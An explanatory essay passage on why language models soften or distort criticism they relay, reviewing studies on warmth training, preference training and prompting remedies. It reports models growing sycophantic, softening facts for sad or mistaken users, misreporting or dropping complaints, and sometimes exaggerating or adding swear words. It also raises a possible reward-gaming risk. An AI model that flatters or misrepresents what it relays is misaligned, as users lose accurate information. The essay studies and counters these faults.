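Developers often train models to be friendly, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what else this training changes. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

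On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat, their error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Sadness had the largest effect of any personal detail, with a gap of 11.9 points when the user expressed it.

Models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did not show this pattern. They did about as well as the original models or better, so training alone did not cause it. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, which shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any measurable change in one of the main effects of safety training.

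A developer who wanted only a kinder tone could therefore end up with a model that also softens the facts. It is less clear whether this extends to relayed criticism, because nobody has given the warm models a harsh letter to translate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions GPT-4o was given for rewriting the training examples. GPT-4o was to offer "gentle comfort, especially with challenging or complicated information", but also to keep "quoted text exactly as provided". The examples should therefore have contained warm remarks around unaltered quotations, roughly as a faithful relay to an upset person would. But the models learned to get facts wrong even though the examples were meant to keep the facts right, so they may also have learned to alter quotations.

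### What preference training rewards

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that raters choose a softened summary over a faithful one 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds that the model writes the softened version by:

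exp(reward difference / β)

The number β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β set to 0.1, the odds of softening grow about 58-fold, so a model that used to soften 20% of its summaries would now soften about 94%, although four raters in ten preferred the faithful version.

Preference training could contribute to all four causes. It would produce sycophancy most directly if the ratings came from users, because the person who rates a relayed criticism is often its target. The brother might give a thumbs-up to the mild version of his sister's letter without knowing it had been softened, because he reads her language badly. Paid raters with nothing at stake might still like calm, professional prose whatever it reports, which would reward flattening. If their guidelines told them to mark down offensive language and made no exception for translations, the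 model would learn to remove slurs that somebody else wrote. Raters who don't reread the source can't notice that a complaint is missing, so their ratings wouldn't discourage the model from dropping it.

The evidence is strongest for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues used ELEPHANT to score existing preference datasets and found that the datasets reward socially sycophantic answers. OpenAI's account of its excessively sycophantic GPT-4o update is consistent with this finding. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, but this figure measures opinion, and the experts disagreed about what sycophancy includes.

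The warmth experiment complicates this account. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only to imitate warm examples, with no further preference training, yet the models still became more sycophantic. They suggest that training for warmth could bring out a pattern the models had already learned from conversations in which people trade honesty for warmth. Alternatively, earlier preference training may have created the pattern and the warm examples strengthened it. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because all five models had already been through their developers' own training.

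The link between the other three causes and preference training is mostly conjecture. For example, Ferrara and colleagues' explanation for the missing slurs is untested. Compression doesn't depend on special training, since any short summary loses detail.

Some open models, such as OLMo 2, come with versions from before and after preference training. Running the experiment with three askers on each version would show whether the extra softening for targets begins before or after that training. If it begins before, the model probably learned it from the way people write to each other.

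## Getting a faithful relay

A user who types only "summarise this" leaves the model to decide how much of the criticism to keep. A more detailed request limits that freedom and can also produce an answer the user can check.

### Steps for the user

Anyone who needs the criticism intact can take these steps:

1. Name the task and say what the result is for. "Summarise this review so that I can decide whether to withdraw the report" tells the model that severity matters.
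2. Ask for a list of every criticism and demand, each with the author's exact words, before any summary. Say that the list may be empty.
3. Ask the model to state each point as strongly as the author did, neither milder nor harsher.
4. Ask it to put any advice, comfort or comment of its own in a separate part at the end.
5. Check the list against the source.

The list of quotations should come before the summary because a model chooses each word based on the words before it. When it starts the summary, it has already written out the harsh sentences. If it wrote the summary first, it could pick only quotations that fit the summary.

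A user can search the source for each quotation in seconds and find any that the model invented. The search can't reveal a criticism that the model left out, so the user also has to look through the source for passages that no quotation covers. Even the brother who reads his sister's language badly can do this if he asks for each quotation in the original, with a translation beside it. He can then ask about the uncovered passages, and a bilingual friend could check the few lines that matter most.

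Writing "a report" instead of "my report" may also help. In one experiment, models found fault less often when the person at fault was the one asking, although it tested the models' own opinions rather than how they relay someone else's.

For the analyst's note, the colleague could write:

> Summarise this review of a report. I need to know how serious the problems are. First list every criticism and demand, with the reviewer's exact words. Then write a summary of at most 30 words that keeps the overall verdict and states each point as strongly as the review does, neither milder nor harsher. Put any comments of your own under a separate heading at the end.

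A good answer might look like this (an illustration, not the output of a real model):

| Criticism or demand | Reviewer's exact words |
|---|---|
| Careless work on the methods | "The methods section is careless." |
| Figures that conflict with the text | "Two of the five figures contradict the text." |
| Report not good enough for a client | "I would not have let this go to a client." |
| New statistics before the next sending | "Redo the statistics before you send it again" |
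| A competent checker | "have someone competent check them" |

> Summary: This is not fit for a client. The methods are careless, and two of the five figures contradict the text. The introduction is clear. Redo the statistics before resending, and have someone competent check them.
>
> Comments: None.

The summary has 27 words, two more than the softened one. It keeps all 17 points of severity by the ratings used earlier, compared with 4 in the softened version. For a note this short, the colleague would do better to read the original. The procedure is more useful for a ten-page review or a letter in a foreign language.

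An author who wants a model to deliver criticism can dictate the one sentence the message must include, then read the draft before it is sent. The analyst, for example, could dictate "the statistics need redoing before this goes out". Asking a second model how the draft sounds is less reliable, because GPT-5.4 read mild disagreement as strong in the debate experiment.

### Telling a model to preserve the tone

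Researchers have tested remedies similar to some of these steps, but none of the experiments below tested the list of quotations or the whole procedure.

The instruction closest to the third step comes from Alessa and colleagues, who told three small models to be unbiased summarisers, preserve the original sentiment and not omit the middle of the text. They also tried fourteen other remedies for summaries, including one that made negative words less likely as the model wrote. The table shows how often the summary's tone was labelled differently from the source's.

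| Model and material | No remedy | Instruction to preserve sentiment | Negative words made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, product reviews | 14.9% | 24.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, product reviews | 14.5% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Phi-3-mini, product reviews | 34.5% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, news interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% | 24.9% |
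| Phi-3-mini, news interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% | 28.9% |

The plain instruction worked better than every other remedy for all three models on the interviews, but it prevented only about 10 changes in 1,000 summaries. On product reviews, it helped Phi-3-mini a great deal but made the other two models worse.

The instruction may not be the only cause of that. All fifteen remedies raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate on product reviews, including several that had nothing to do with tone. Nearly all of them also made summaries draw more on the start of the source, even the one that shuffled the sentences first. Perhaps the runs with remedies differed from those without in some other way, such as summary length.

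No single remedy worked best in every case. For Phi-3-mini on product reviews, the lowest rate (22.5%) came from making the model explain its word choices as it wrote and rejecting any word whose explanation mentioned flipping the sentiment. For Llama-3-8B on the same reviews, the lowest rate came from making negative words less likely, which could also make complaints milder.

That last method multiplies the probability of each word on a list of negative words by 0.3. Suppose that a model is about to describe the methods section and gives "careless" a probability of 60% and "uneven" 40%, and that only "careless" is on the list. The new probability of "careless" is:

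(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.31

The harsher word was the likelier choice before the change and is the less likely one after it.

The method could still improve the score, because most Amazon reviews are favourable. A favourable review is more likely to keep its positive label if its summary contains fewer negative words, and these gains could outweigh the damage to negative reviews. On the interviews, where far more texts lost a negative label than a positive one, the method raised the rate for all three models, by 2.7 to 7.5 percentage points. This increase is consistent with the method weakening criticism, but doesn't prove that it did. The method also made words from the middle of the text more likely, and Alessa and colleagues don't give the direction of the changes for this method. Developers should check the negative reviews separately before using it.

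### Making a model check its own work

In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues tested several ways to preserve an opinion when one model writes it up and another reads it. Most had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, which preserved 57.0% of stances without them. Averaging five readings with the answer options shuffled gave 56.9%, showing the model three worked examples gave 57.3%, and making it name the stance before choosing a letter gave 58.9%. Reflection, which meant telling the model to compare its answer with the stance or the argument and revise it if necessary, gave 58.6%.

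Reflection worked better on GPT-5.4, particularly when the model also had more time to reason:

| Request to GPT-5.4 | Stances preserved |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.3% |
| Reflection | 61.3% |
| Reflection as an impartial third party | 63.7% |
| The same, with medium reasoning effort | 77.5% |

Liu and colleagues didn't test medium reasoning effort without reflection, so the extra reasoning alone might have achieved most of this. A user whose chat assistant offers a longer thinking mode can try both, though the answer will take longer.

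The improvement came entirely from mild opinions. GPT-5.4 preserved mild disagreement 13.6% of the time without a remedy and 66.6% with the full remedy. For strong disagreement, the rate fell from 98.2% to 91.8%. If these results for debate arguments also hold for relayed criticism, the remedy would mostly keep gentle reviewers from sounding harsh, and would do little to stop harsh reviews from being softened.

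### Counting opinions first

When there are many reviews, a user can ask the model to count the opinions before it summarises them. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) borrowed this idea for *REFER* from research on human reasoning, which found that people handle "4 out of 8" better than abstract probabilities. Their prompt tells the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They tested it with five models on sets of eight Amazon reviews and on political tweets.

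The prompt alone made summaries slightly less fair on the Amazon sets where three-quarters of the reviews leaned one way. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the prompt helped the four larger models. GPT-4o scored about 9% better with both than with step-by-step reasoning alone, on a measure of how unevenly a summary treats the two sides. On evenly split sets, the combination made those four models' summaries slightly less fair.

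The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did worse with the combination on the lopsided sets. In one example it skipped the count and wrote that the product had "mixed reviews", while the 70B version began with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative". A user can easily spot this failure because the count is missing.

The summaries were fairest when Huang and colleagues supplied the true counts themselves. Someone with eight reviews can do the same in a few minutes. But in their follow-up study of fairness, Li and colleagues found that a similar prompt, while making summaries cover the different opinions more evenly, also made Gemma 2's summaries much worse, according to a judging model. For relevance, the share of comparisons they won was 51 percentage points below the share they lost. Mistral's summaries declined far less. Counts also don't show how serious the complaints are, since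 "six of eight guests complained" could refer to dust or to cockroaches.

### Rules for translation

Explicit rules changed the style of only one of the three language models that Nishimwe and colleagues tested. They gave each model twelve rules taken from the instructions for human translators, including one to keep open swearing.

With the rules, Gemma-2-9B's score on one collection of tweets rose by about 9 points, mostly because it kept usernames it had been dropping. It also translated some swearing more faithfully, as with the "shitty wake-up", but it gained only 0.21 points on RoCS-MT because its usual style already resembled that collection's tidy translations. Tower, a model trained for translation, gained at most 0.6 points and hardly changed its wording whatever the rules. Llama-3.1-8B generally did worse, partly because it refused more often.

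A user can check how well a model follows an instruction to keep the tone by trying it on a sentence whose force they already know. The instructions also shouldn't conflict. Nishimwe and colleagues suspect that Gemma failed to reproduce stretched words such as "niceeee" partly because another rule told it to correct spelling. Asking a model to "keep the tone and make it professional" creates a similar conflict, which the model may resolve by softening the text.

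### When the remedy goes too far

Telling a model to be blunt can make its output harsher than the source, for example by turning "could be a little clearer" into "confusing". This is why the third step is to keep the criticism as strong as the author made it, with no mention of bluntness.

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from translation. Nishimwe and colleagues noticed that the rules about profanity sometimes made Gemma add swear words or explicit terms that weren't in the source. Someone whose complaint was relayed this way could lose a friendship or a refund.

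Worked examples may have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini three examples, which showed strong agreement, strong disagreement and neutrality, but no mild opinion. With these examples, the model preserved strong disagreement more often (91%, against 78% without them) but mild disagreement less often (20% against 31%). Anyone who gives a model examples of faithful relays should therefore include one with a mild opinion.

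Models can also fail to preserve neutral remarks. When Liu and colleagues added medium reasoning effort to GPT-5.4, it preserved 60.7% of neutral stances, down from 72.1%. A request for "every criticism" could likewise lead a model to treat a neutral sentence as a complaint. Requiring a quotation makes this easier to catch, because the user can see that a sentence such as "the report is 41 pages long" is not a criticism.

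A tester has to look for both softened and exaggerated criticism, since the two can cancel out in an average. If a model lowers one criticism by two points on the severity scale and raises another by two, the mean shift is zero, although the model misreported both. The mean absolute shift, which ignores the direction of each change, is two. Testers should report both means, along with the number of criticisms that became milder and the number that became harsher.

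### What developers can do

Few users will write a 70-word request every time they receive a letter, so developers are better placed to fix the problem. They could start by running the experiment with three askers before each release, although using it to test relayed criticism is still only a proposal.

Such a test needs many letters. With 100 in each group, the margin of error was about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 6 points would take about 900 letters per group, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The developer should also run the test in the chat app, not only through the API.

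There is better evidence for training, at least for balance between opinions. Li and colleagues had a model summarise a set of reviews, then removed a tenth of the reviews, all from the side the summary had favoured, and had the model summarise the rest. They did the same with the side the summary had neglected. They then trained the model to imitate the fairest of the three summaries and avoid the least fair. Training on only 1,000 sets of Amazon reviews removed most of the consistent lean towards one side, and the judging model rated the new summaries at least as highly as the old ones. In a small check with 30 pairs, people judged this method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and a standard training method's summary fairer in 9.

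A developer could adapt this to a single letter by softening one criticism, having the model summarise the altered letter, and using the result as an example of a bad summary of the original. The bad examples should also include summaries of a harsher version, or the model might learn that harsher is always better. Li and colleagues measured only which opinions a summary covered, so their results don't show whether this would teach a model to preserve the severity of a criticism.

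Liu and colleagues suggest using the stance preservation rate as a reward in training, but they haven't tried it. The model could learn stock phrases that another copy of itself reliably recognises as "mild disagreement" but that mean little to a person, so human readers would have to check that the messages had become clearer to them too.

Developers could also have the model disclose any change of tone, with a line such as "I replaced two insults; the original wording is available." None of these experiments tested such notices. Notices would work best for deliberate changes, because a model that habitually turns "redo" into "revisit" may not detect the change. An app that displays the source next to every translation or summary doesn't rely on the model to detect its own changes. For a reader who doesn't know the source language, the app could link each translated sentence to its original,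 so that a friend or a second translation program can check any important sentence.
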